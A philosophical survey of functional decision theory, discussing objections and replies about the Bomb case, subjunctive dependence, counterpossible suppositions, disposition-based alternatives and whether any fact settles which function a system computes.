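MacAskill also describes a case, called Bomb, in which he thinks FDT's advice is plainly wrong. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

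CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the box would be empty. He objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff.

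The case for Left is clearest when we treat the decision as a choice of code. Code that takes Left even after reading the note leads to death only when the predictor has made a mistake. If burning to death is as bad as losing *L* dollars, the expected cost of this code is *L* divided by a trillion trillion. Code that takes Right always costs $100. Left is therefore the better code unless *L* is more than a hundred trillion trillion.

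Casper accepts this calculation only if somebody wrote the agent's code long ago, the predictor understood it and simulated it accurately, and the agent received it unaltered. On those assumptions, the case is a more dramatic version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the best code takes Left. Without them, Casper finds the case underdescribed, because it isn't clear what the predictor knew about the agent or whose choices she predicted when she earned her astonishing record. If she based her predictions on something like eye colour, no choice of code would have changed where she put the bomb, and the agent should pay the $100.

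MacAskill also does not say whether the simulated agent read a note, a gap that commenters discussed after Heighn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, defended FDT's answer in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). If it didn't, the bomb's position depends on what the code does without a note, and the agent can respond differently to a warning. Code that takes Left when there is no note, and Right after a warning, almost always gets an empty box for free. In the rare case of a mistake, it pays $100 and lives. FDT allows that code, so on this reading it gives the answer MacAskill wants.

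Suppose instead that the simulated agent read the same kind of note. A predictor who always leaves an honest note can't maintain her low error rate with every agent, because some agents will do the opposite of whatever she predicts in the note. This supports Casper's complaint that the error rate means little until we know which agents it covers.

However, one can fill these gaps without changing FDT's advice. In the version of Bomb in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, both boxes are transparent and there is no note. The predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and the error rate applies to exactly that situation. FDT still recommends Left when the agent sees the bomb there.

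Heighn defends taking Left by arguing that the agent does not know for certain that it will burn to death. The simulated agent sees the same things as the real one, so neither can tell which one it is, and for the simulated agent, taking Left leads to an empty box and no fee. But one commenter asked what would happen if the predictor had carefully analysed the agent's brain instead of running a simulation. There would then be no simulated agent, yet FDT's calculation would be the same, so uncertainty about being a simulation can't be what justifies taking Left in general.

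Casper says more candidly that the best code for problems like this one commits the agent to a suboptimal decision in the rare case where the predictor was wrong. So Casper and MacAskill largely agree that someone looking at a real bomb does badly by taking Left. They disagree about whether that counts against the theory, because Casper evaluates the code and MacAskill evaluates the act.

### The predictor who counts past games

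Casper's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares's original definition misses some predictors also drew a reply. In *Critiquing Scasper's Definition of Subjunctive Dependence* (10 January 2022), Heighn argued that the definition already covers a predictor who works from past behaviour.

Heighn's predictor has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times, and she expects one-boxing if and only if the agent took one box in more than half of those games. She only counts past choices, without modeling the agent or computing its decision function. But the agent computed that function in each of the 100 games and is computing it again now. The past and present choices therefore depend on the same function in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares define, and the past choices caused the prediction in the ordinary way.

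In the graph for this case, arrows run from the output of the decision procedure to all 101 choices. The first 100 choices determine the count, the count determines the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. If the procedure returns "two boxes", every past self took two boxes, box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If it returns "one box", every past self took one box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

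This seems like a fair reading of FDT. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes the theory as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm", and that phrase doesn't exclude earlier instances in the same body. The predictor resembles the scribe in Paris, whose copying Yudkowsky and Soares already counted as subjunctive dependence.

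Casper conceded most of the point and called the essay's argument an accidental straw man, since it had attacked something closer to MacAskill's account of the definition than to Yudkowsky and Soares's own. In partial defense, Casper said that Yudkowsky and Soares had never given an example of the minimum needed for subjunctive dependence.

But Casper maintained that the new definition helps when an agent can change strategy. Someone who has taken one box 100 times might want to outwit the predictor in the next game. Casper thought this person should not regard the prediction as depending on the coming choice, and that the source-code definition gives that answer. The original definition seemed to Casper to leave the person unsure whether to say the dependence had held "so far" or to wait until the games were over and decide in retrospect. Heighn replied that both definitions give the same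 answer. There is no full dependence under either one if the code changes between games, or if it stays fixed but takes the history of play as an input and responds differently each time.

### Whether the procedure takes the round into account

Heighn's answer holds up when we work through the example. Suppose first that the procedure ignores which round it is. It then gives the same output in all 101 games. Under the same-function definition, the present choice and the count both depend on that output. Under the source-code definition, the agent can choose between code that always takes one box and code that always takes two, and the count correctly predicts what either would do. The choice and the count are therefore dependent under both definitions, and the agent should take one box.

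Now suppose the procedure takes the round number as an input. It can return "one box" for rounds 1 to 100 and "two boxes" for round 101. The last output is a separate variable, and none of the earlier choices depends on it. One could also choose code that behaves this way, and the predictor would be wrong about it. The prediction doesn't depend on the last choice under either definition, so the agent should take both boxes, and will leave with $1,001,000 if most of the earlier choices were for one box.

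If the games continue, an agent who knows the predictor's rule can exploit it indefinitely by taking one box just over half the time. Heighn credits this observation to a conversation with Soares. The predictor always expects one-boxing and always fills box B, so the agent gets $1,000,000 in some games and $1,001,000 in the others. If *r* is the share of games in which the agent takes one box, the average is:

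r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000

With 51 one-box games in every 100, the average is $1,000,490. As *r* falls towards one half, it approaches $1,000,500. Either average is better than that from always taking one box, but the agent doesn't need FDT to achieve it, because taking one box today keeps the count above half and so causes later boxes to be full. A follower of CDT who expected many more games would do the same.

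The second version is more realistic for people. A person who remembers the earlier games has a different input each time, even without counting them, and can decide to make an exception this time. Past behaviour is still good evidence of what such a person will do, but a prediction based on it depends on the present choice only if the person would treat the present round like the earlier ones.

### What the two definitions disagree about

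The two definitions give the same result for the example that divided Casper and Heighn, as long as both sides settle what the procedure takes as input. Heighn also doubted that any significant problem could satisfy Casper's definition without satisfying the original. Heighn argued that a decision procedure can affect the world only where somebody or something computes at least part of it.

That seems too quick. Imagine a predictor who reads programs without running them and has noticed that those containing a certain routine nearly always take one box. She has seen none of the agent's past choices, and she computes nothing that the agent computes, unless recognising a routine counts as computing part of the program. Yet if the agent had run different code, she would have read a different text. Her predictions largely pass Casper's test, but it is unclear whether they satisfy the original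 definition.

They do not pass it completely, because someone could write a program that contains the routine and takes both boxes. The same difficulty affects the predictor who counts past games. If one may choose any code, one could choose code that takes one box 100 times and then takes both, which breaks the correlation. Casper's definition was meant to include this predictor, but it does so only if the choice is restricted to code that treats every round alike. The source-code definition therefore needs a range of codes to choose from, just as the same-function definition needs a way of telling when two systems compute the same function. Casper doesn't say how to set the range.

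The definitions also differ in what they vary. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the procedure and imagine that it returned a different output, while Casper imagines replacing the procedure. The difference matters only if someone reacts to more than what the agent chooses. Casper describes such a case, in which a powerful "mind police" agent reads people's source code and destroys anyone who uses FDT, whatever they choose. An agent choosing its code should therefore avoid FDT, but an FDT agent choosing an output can't escape unless it can overwrite its own code. Casper thinks the agent would be better off overwriting it, but finds it unclear whether doing so would still count as following FDT.

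People seldom read anything like source code when they predict each other, and they punish or reward choices more often than methods of choosing. A lender who has been repaid ten times and expects to be repaid again is much closer to Heighn's predictor. On either definition, her forecast depends on the borrower's next decision if he would decide about this loan the way he decided about the others, but not if he could keep his record clean for years and then default on the last one.

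## The view that only the kind of agent matters

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a decision procedure returning something else, which is harder than imagining it replaced, as Casper does, because a function's output is a mathematical fact. If a decision function returns "one box" on some input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is always 7336. So when an FDT agent compares two options, at least one of the outputs she supposes is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such counterpossibles. One way to avoid the problem is for the agent to suppose instead that she is a different kind of agent, which is possible.

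### What follows from a wrong sum

If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then 7336 would equal 3159, because the sum is 7336. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a box containing $1,000,000 would contain nothing.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, worries that FDT's calculations would have the same problem. Mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is absurd, as when they prove that there is no largest prime. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent would then have no reason to prefer either option.

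The agent might decline to draw all these conclusions, but Schwarz thinks her probabilities would then be incoherent. Coherence requires someone who is certain of some statements to be certain of whatever follows from them. While the agent imagines the function returning something else, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything if she doubted that 0 and 1 were different. But basic arithmetic entails that the function did not return that output, so she would be certain of the premises while denying the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility reasoning from simpler principles, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

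Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a forecast would change if her function's output were different, and people seem to do that fairly well. The comparison with conjectures works well for an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do. It is less helpful for Fiona, who is almost certain that her function returns "one box" and still has to consider the alternative.

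### Supposing oneself to be different

Schwarz does not see why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This claim is contingent, because some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that an FDT agent remains certain that she follows FDT whatever else she supposes, and Schwarz complains that they give no reason for this.

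Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes talk about kinds of agent too. In one of their cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing as a policy then costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000, so Fiona, the agent who follows functional decision theory, refuses even after she has been blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it is advantageous to be "the kind of agent that makes such decisions".

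Schwarz calls FDT's advice in such cases insane. He thinks it is irrelevant that people who refuse blackmail seldom get letters, because someone who has already received one can't choose not to be blackmailed. His alternative supposition would make FDT easier to state coherently, but he does not think it would make the theory right.

### Kocurek's two readings

Kocurek develops the same idea into an argument that people rarely need counterpossibles. He favours CDT, but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of discussion. He writes the value that FDT assigns to an act as:

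FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

Here Δ is the situation the agent faces, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and V(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. The function δ represents the agent's decision procedure by giving each option *x* a score, and argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a means that *a* scores highest. Unlike the single bar in EDT's formula, the double bar introduces a supposition, so P(s ‖ A) is the probability that *s* would be true if A were true.

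The supposition is impossible on only one interpretation of δ. The question of whether the number of planets, which is eight, could have been nine is ambiguous in a similar way. On a de re reading, the question is about the number eight, which could not have been nine. On a de dicto reading, it is about how many planets there are, and there could have been nine.

Yudkowsky and Soares read δ de re, as a name for the particular function that the agent actually runs. A conditional that supposes this function had a different output is therefore a counterpossible. On the de dicto reading, δ stands for whichever function the agent runs in the situation she imagines. A one-boxer who supposes that "my procedure recommends two boxes" then supposes something false but possible, because she might have had another procedure. Kocurek argues that this reading still gives FDT's advocates most of the verdicts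 they want, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion.

The two readings coincide only for an agent who meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

The plain δ is the function the agent actually runs, and δ̂ is whichever function she runs in the imagined situation. Such an agent remains certain that she would be running the same function, whether she supposes that her procedure, whichever it is, recommended *a* or that her actual function did. Given some modest assumptions about how suppositions work, the de dicto reading then gives the same probabilities as the de re one, and the agent is again supposing something impossible.

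Kocurek thinks people seldom meet this condition because they don't know which procedure they run or would run. Asking what would have happened if some function *f* had returned a different answer is relevant only to someone who is certain that *f* describes how they decide. He mentions exceptions, such as the rare person who learns their procedure from therapy or brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents, which may have access to their source code. Yudkowsky and Soares had such agents in mind from the start when they developed FDT, and they often discuss what FDT itself recommends, as if the agent knew that FDT was her procedure.

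However, self-knowledge is not enough to meet Counterfactual Robustness. A woman who learned from a brain scan exactly how she decides could still naturally think that if she had been a two-boxer, her brain would have been different. Kocurek notes that the condition conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible situation, however strange, is closer to reality than any impossible one. An artificial agent that has read its own code could likewise suppose that its programmers had written something else. Of Kocurek's human examples, only the convinced theorist clearly meets the condition, because she is certain of her procedure even when she supposes that its advice was different.

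Yudkowsky and Soares model an agent who doesn't know which function she runs. In their formal version of the smoking lesion, the lesion determines whether Fiona likes smoking, and therefore which of two functions determines what she does. If she likes it, the formula intervenes on the output of the smoking-lover's function. That output controls her act only if she has the lesion, so smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking, where *p* is her probability of having it. The de re reading can therefore handle uncertainty about oneself. A theorist can use the formula to work out what Fiona will do, but she could not deliberately follow it because she cannot tell which variable it intervenes on, and a person who wants advice needs a supposition that she can identify.

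### A worked case

Suppose that Nora faces Newcomb's problem and does not know how she will decide. She may think about which kind of person does best and act on her conclusion, in which case she will take one box. Or she may give in to the extra $1,000 at the last moment, whatever she has concluded, and take both. Call these the steady procedure and the weak procedure. Nora thinks there is a 60% chance that she follows the steady one. The predictor has watched her for years, and is right 99% of the time about which of the two procedures a person follows.

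On the de dicto reading, Nora first supposes that her procedure, whichever it is, recommends one box. Only the steady procedure does, so she is supposing that she runs it and that the predictor has been watching someone who runs it. She then supposes that her procedure recommends two boxes, which means that she runs the weak one. The chance of a full box is 99% on the first supposition and 1% on the second, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as for Fiona. But Nora does not have to suppose anything impossible or find out which procedure she runs, and the calculation does not use her 60%.

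CDT uses Nora's probability that the box is full, which is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 59.8%. It keeps this figure fixed whichever option she considers, so taking one box is worth $598,000 and taking both is worth $599,000.

The recommendation to take one box may not help Nora. If she runs the weak procedure, she will take both boxes and probably get $1,000.

### Running a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a proposal much like this one, which they call FDT′. An agent who follows FDT′ goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do if she ran each of them instead of her own, and copies the best. Her own function, *d*, does this searching and is not on the list.

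They object that the predictor has predicted the output of *d*, so if the agent merely imagines running some other function *f*, the prediction stays the same and no longer matches what she does. To restore the match, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* had predicted it as if it behaved like *f*. She is then asking how *d* would be predicted if it behaved in a way it can't, which is the kind of question FDT′ was meant to avoid.

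The objection assumes that the predictor would still have been predicting *d* if the agent had been running *f*. This is not true of Nora's predictor, who makes her forecast by watching Nora. If Nora had been running another procedure, the predictor would have seen her behave differently and made a different forecast. The forecast changes for ordinary causal reasons, so we don't have to imagine *d* behaving like *f*. The de dicto reading also allows Nora's own procedure to be among the candidates.

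But the objection does apply to some twins. Suppose that people who run the steady procedure cooperate and people who run the weak one defect. Nora runs the steady procedure and plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against a stranger who happens to run it too. If Nora had been running the weak procedure, the stranger would still have cooperated, and Nora would have received $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. On the de dicto reading she should therefore defect. To make the stranger's choice vary with hers, she would have to suppose that the steady procedure recommended defecting, which is again a counterpossible. If the twin is instead a copy made from Nora last week, she can suppose that she was different before the copying. The copy would then have been different too, so she should cooperate.

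Kocurek does not include the twin dilemma among the cases that the de dicto reading gets right. FDT's original supposition is much broader. As Schwarz describes it, if FDT recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would have taken two boxes. He uses this breadth to argue against FDT in a case about a son and his father.

### The difference has to predate the prediction

Nora's calculation works only if she imagines having been different for some time. If she imagines that her procedure changed this morning, after the predictor had left, the contents of box B would be the same, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more than taking box B alone. Schwarz makes a related point about ordinary English. If box B is empty and someone asks what would happen if you took it alone, the natural answer is that you would get an empty box. To answer that you would get a million, you must reason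 backwards from the choice to an earlier difference that would have led to it. Schwarz allows that people can understand the question this way when the predictor is very reliable, but he thinks the other reading is still available.

The de dicto reading therefore needs procedures that last from the prediction to the choice. Let *k* be the probability that if Nora's procedure were different now, it would have been different in the same way when the predictor studied her. With probability 1 − *k*, the contents of the box do not vary with the supposition. One-boxing is better when:

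k × 0.98 × $1,000,000 > $1,000

The 0.98 is the difference between a 99% and a 1% chance of a full box. With a million dollars at stake, Nora should take one box if *k* is more than about one in a thousand, so her way of deciding needs to be only slightly stable. If a full box held only $2,000, *k* would have to be more than 0.51. The stakes in most everyday favours and promises are closer to the $2,000 case, so the person's way of deciding must be fairly stable. Someone who became a one-boxer by reading philosophy after the predictor studied her has no reason of this kind to take one box.

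Nora must also avoid supposing too much about the past. In the smoking lesion, the lesion makes people the smoking kind. If she imagines being that kind because she has the lesion, she will abstain, like a follower of EDT. To conclude that she should smoke, she must imagine being a different kind of agent without changing what made her the kind she is. This is an intervention on her character, much like Casper's choice of code. It works well if the predictor studied Nora herself. But if the predictor relied on her genes or her parents, or made the forecast before she was born, the intervention doesn't change the forecast and she should take both boxes.

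Another difficulty is how much else about the agent to change when supposing a different output. Schwarz asks whether an FDT agent who supposes a different output in one problem may hold her outputs in other problems fixed. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. This worry is at least as serious on the de dicto reading, because people's dispositions are linked. Someone who would never give in to a blackmailer might also be too stubborn to settle a reasonable dispute. Schwarz's phrase "in the present decision problem" limits the supposition to one choice, but people can't always change one disposition at a time.

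### Gauthier, Fisher and the choice of a starting point

Philosophers had proposed judging choices by dispositions well before FDT. Schwarz complains that the version of the paper he refereed did not mention two proposals that closely resemble FDT, David Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes Gauthier's 1986 test, under which a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Greene restates this in terms of plans: an agent should perform an act if it is part of a plan that maximised expected utility at an earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the recommended act depends on which earlier time is used, because the best plan is to take one box before the prediction is made and both boxes afterwards. Greene points out that Gauthier doesn't say which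 time to use.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises Gauthier's version and defends the result against CDT. Fisher evaluates dispositions at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape them in the normal way before the choice. In Newcomb's problem he puts this point before the predictor appears, so his theory recommends taking one box. He argues that his theory is better suited than CDT to the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. He does not rest his case on intuitions about examples, which he thinks give no strong reason to prefer either theory.

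Other theories in this family face the same question about time. Greene discusses Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", who sticks to her plans. She will take one box if she resolved to do so before the prediction, but someone who first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her has made no such resolution. Christopher Meacham's theory asks what the agent would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence at all. But without evidence, she could not tell whether the prediction had already been made. Greene calculates that, with a nearly perfect predictor, she would bind herself to two-boxing if she thought the chance that she could still influence the prediction was less than one in a thousand.

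One can also object to judging an act by the disposition behind it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes a writer who used to think Newcomb's problem showed that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. He changed his mind when he began asking which decision theory does best instead of which decision does best at the time. Greene treats these questions as two experiments that vary different things. If we vary only the act, two-boxers do better, and if we vary the agent's decision theory early enough, one-boxers do. Both results are correct. Greene prefers to vary the theory because it seems odd for rationality to be a handicap, but defenders of CDT still evaluate the act.

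An agent's decision theory could not have influenced a prediction made before the agent was born. In that case, Greene says, the experiment's comparison of one-boxers with two-boxers would test whatever produces such agents, not how rationally they decide.

### Whether the result is still FDT

The de dicto version is probably not FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it. They ask, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", rather than what would happen if the agent used a different process to decide. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT improves on CDT by recognising that logical dependencies, as well as causal ones, matter to decisions. Nora's calculation uses no logical dependencies, only the causal influence of her procedure on what the predictor saw, which led to the forecast.

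The de dicto version is closer to Fisher's theory, or to Casper's meta-causal one. This may matter little to a person whose friends, lenders and employers predict her from what they have seen of her. She can keep most of FDT's practical advice about dealing with them without imagining that mathematics is different, provided she is willing to judge acts by dispositions. But she loses the arguments for cooperating with a stranger who merely thinks as she does and for one-boxing when the prediction was made before she was born, because those arguments still need counterpossibles.

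Kocurek thinks counterpossibles are manageable anyway. Philosophers already have several accounts of them, some with impossible worlds and some with causal graphs that include mathematical facts. He favours treating a counterpossible as a change in what words mean. On this account, someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 3159 is considering an interpretation of the symbols on which that sentence is true. He answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities by distinguishing the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. The agent may accept a sentence together with what she calls its negation, while the theorist describes her with probabilities that obey the usual laws. To find out what depends on a supposition, she considers pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the supposition true, and checks what else is true there. Kocurek admits that there are vastly many such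 pairs and that context determines which are reasonable. For the calculators on opposite sides of the globe, one could pair the new meaning of "+" with a world where both display 3159 or one where both still display 7336. Anyone who chooses between these pairs is already deciding whether the displays depend on the sum.

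## The sceptical view: no fact settles which function a person computes

The same-function definition works only if there is a fact about which function a system computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that physical facts never determine this, even for calculators. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a predictor or a fellow prisoner computes the same function as the agent, and therefore no fact about what FDT recommends.

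### A calculator with its minus signs reversed

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not, so for 2 + 2 it displays −4. The sign may mean the same there as it does here, in which case the foreign machine computes a different function from ours, adding the numbers and then reversing the sign of the answer. Or people there may write positive answers with a minus sign, in which case both machines simply add. Nobody could find out which by taking the machines apart, because the difference lies in how people read the display.

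He then applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Whether she ran the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the physical states of her simulation, and he thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and taking both under another. Requiring only a similar algorithm would not help, because similarity also depends on interpretation.

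MacAskill allows that philosophers have theories of when a physical system performs a computation, but most of these require a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation. There are usually many such mappings, so one system performs many computations at once. Under one of these mappings, some part of the US economy might happen to mirror an FDT agent's decision procedure. If she supposed that her procedure had returned a different output, she would then also have to suppose that the economy was different, and that might matter more to her than the money in the boxes.

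### How much relabelling to allow

One reader replied to MacAskill that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that a fixed relabelling turns either one into the other. If a simulation of the agent answers in French, she should compare taking one box while it returns "une boîte" with taking two while it returns "deux boîtes". The simulation may also run faster than she does or use less power, but those differences don't affect what goes into box B. On this view, the decision problem determines which interpretation to use, because the predictor fills the box in response to some states of the simulation and not others.

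This is a good answer to the calculator example. Whether it also works for the economy example depends on how freely we may relabel. Suppose a decision procedure chooses between two acts in each of *n* situations, so it might compute any of 2ⁿ functions. If we may swap the names of the acts, but only in all situations at once, a function picked at random matches the agent's with probability 2/2ⁿ. With only one situation the match is certain, and any coin lying on a table "computes" the agent's choice once we give heads the right label. With ten situations the chance is 1 in 512, and with twenty, less than 1 in 500,000.

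Accidental matches come back if we may also pair up the situations however we like. A procedure that picks each act in five of ten situations would then match about a quarter of all possible functions, because only the number of times it picks each act would matter. The economy is a threat only if we allow such pairings, for example matching "someone offers me two boxes" with "the price of copper rises" just because that makes the two lists agree.

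*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), repeats the calculator argument. A reader replied with a stricter account of computation from the philosopher David Chalmers, who describes a computation as a set of parts, each with its own states. A physical system performs the computation only if its own parts correspond to these and would change in the corresponding way from any combination of states, including combinations that never arise. By this standard, the two calculators can still count as the same machine with different labels. The economy almost certainly doesn't perform a person's computation, since it would have to contain something organised like a human brain. The reader was willing to accept that if it did, the person's choice would make a slight difference to the economy.

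Chalmers's account excludes accidental matches by requiring systems to match in detail, but two people's brains do not. To say that two strangers share a decision procedure, we have to describe their brains much more coarsely, and the coarser the description, the more easily something else will fit it by accident. An intermediate level of description may fit two like-minded people and little else, but nobody has identified it.

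In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski agreed that the indeterminacy is a serious challenge for FDT. But he pointed out that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes also needs there to be facts about computation. Accepting MacAskill's scepticism would therefore mean giving up that view of suffering. Demski's argument still leaves open which facts about computation would connect one person's choice with another's.

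### Whether a function determines anything

A commenter who argued with Heighn about subjunctive dependence raised a different objection. An engineer building a device to square numbers starts with the function and designs the device to fit it, so in a sense the function explains the device's outputs. But the brain evolved without anyone first specifying a decision function for it, and it does whatever its physical organisation makes it do. We can list what it would have done in other situations in a table, and that table is the function. On this view, the brain's actual and hypothetical outputs determine the function, and FDT has the order backwards.

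Heighn replied that a person's brain implements some decision procedure, which determines what the body does. The commenter accepted that a physical computation in the brain determines the act, but denied that a mathematical function does.

The distinction matters little when a predictor has studied the agent, because the same organisation of the agent's brain that produced the observed behaviour will also produce the choice. The distinction matters much more between strangers. Suppose Ann and Bo have never met, but both catch the 8:10 bus on dry days and the 7:50 when it rains. One table describes them both. If Ann had caught the 7:50 on a dry day, the table would no longer describe her, but it would still describe Bo. So even if one function summarises two people's behaviour, that is no reason to think their behaviour would change together.

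FDT's defenders have a better answer when people work something out. Nobody designed accountants' brains to add, yet two accountants who check the same column of figures will reach the same total, and the fact that this total is correct helps explain why they agree. Each has learned to correct mistakes until the answer is right. Two people who reason carefully about a prisoner's dilemma may be like the accountants rather than like Ann and Bo. But this requires careful people to converge on an answer to the dilemma, and decision theorists who have studied Newcomb's problem for years still disagree about it. The comparison is weaker still for choices people make from habit or mood.

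### Reading signs and running models

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, that inclines people to take one box and also causes a mindless process to put money in box B. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process involves a person who looks for the condition and fills the box if she sees that it will make the agent take one box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's followers would now want to take one box, since somebody is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that her presence should matter so much. She might understand what she is doing only barely or only partly, but FDT's advice would have to switch at some level of understanding.

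Another version of the argument makes the condition itself gradually more complicated, without adding a person, until it works like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would have to switch the advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

A commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* at MIRI denied that adding an observer makes a difference. The commenter argued that the condition does not depend on the agent's decision, so an FDT agent should take both boxes whether or not somebody reads it. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to a predictor who looks at eye colour. But it doesn't help with the gradual series, in which the condition turns into something that models the agent.

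The same commenter pointed out that small changes often change which choice is best. If the price of one hotel keeps rising, a traveller should at some point book the other. Demski added that CDT's advice can switch in the same way when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she is in and her probabilities shift slightly.

These comparisons leave out the jump in value that a strict same-function definition produces. When the traveller switches hotels, the two cost the same, so switching a little too early or too late hardly matters. But suppose every predictor in the series is 99% accurate. Just before the predictor counts as computing the agent's function, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Just after, taking one box is worth $979,000 more. The two predictors are almost identical and equally accurate, so it is hard to see what could justify the difference.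 FDT can avoid the jump only if dependence increases gradually along the series. An agent who is unsure where the line falls would also see the values change smoothly, but she would still be assuming that there is a sharp line.

### A father who may have followed FDT

If the standard of sameness is loose enough, the agent's choice may depend on people she would never have thought of. In Schwarz's example Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT in his place would take his existence as settled, decide against having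 children and live a better life.

Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that not existing is worth 0, a miserable life 60 and a good life 100. Let *q* be the probability that the father's choice varies with the son's, and assume that otherwise the father would have had a child whatever the son chose. Having children is then worth 60 to the son, and not having them is worth (1 − *q*) × 100, so FDT recommends having children whenever *q* is more than 0.4.

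One of Schwarz's readers objected that the case leads to an infinite regress. If the father had children for the same reason as the son, he must have been thinking of the grandfather, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor had no such reason and would have had no children, so none of the others could exist. Schwarz replied that he never meant the dependence to be certain. The son needs only a significant probability that his father reasoned as he does, and the family could still have started in some other way. Schwarz added that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such cases.

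Another reader complained that the payoffs change with the agent's theory, because not having children leads to a good life for a follower of CDT and to no life at all for a follower of FDT. Schwarz did not respond, but his story contains an answer. If both sons have fathers who followed FDT and had a child, then both sons exist and have the same options, and the son who follows CDT ends up with 100 while the son who follows FDT ends up with 60. The complaint is stronger if sons always inherit their fathers' theory, since a father who followed CDT would not have had a son. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* returns to the question of fairness and argues that if the world is rigged against rational people, being rational will sometimes leave them worse off.

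A third reader argued that the father's choice cannot have been the same as the son's. The son has to consider that he might not have existed, but the father's existence did not depend on his choice in that way, so the two decisions are not connected. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe the choices were the same. He pointed out that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox, and asked for a proper application of FDT to it.

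The published formula supports this reader more than Schwarz allows, because it requires matching inputs, and a father and son will hardly ever have the same beliefs, aims and observations. On that reading *q* is close to zero, so FDT does not recommend having children. But the same reading removes the dependence between almost any two people. FDT's defenders can't apply this strict standard to avoid the objection from Procreation and then a looser one to recommend cooperating with like-minded strangers.

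### Similarity without correlation

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the problem is worst for people who are similar but not identical, such as two brothers. The outputs of their decision functions are mathematical facts, and supposing that one were different doesn't settle whether the other would be too. A predictor in Newcomb's problem will rarely run an exact simulation, so the essay concludes that FDT gives no clear advice even there. A footnote makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated.

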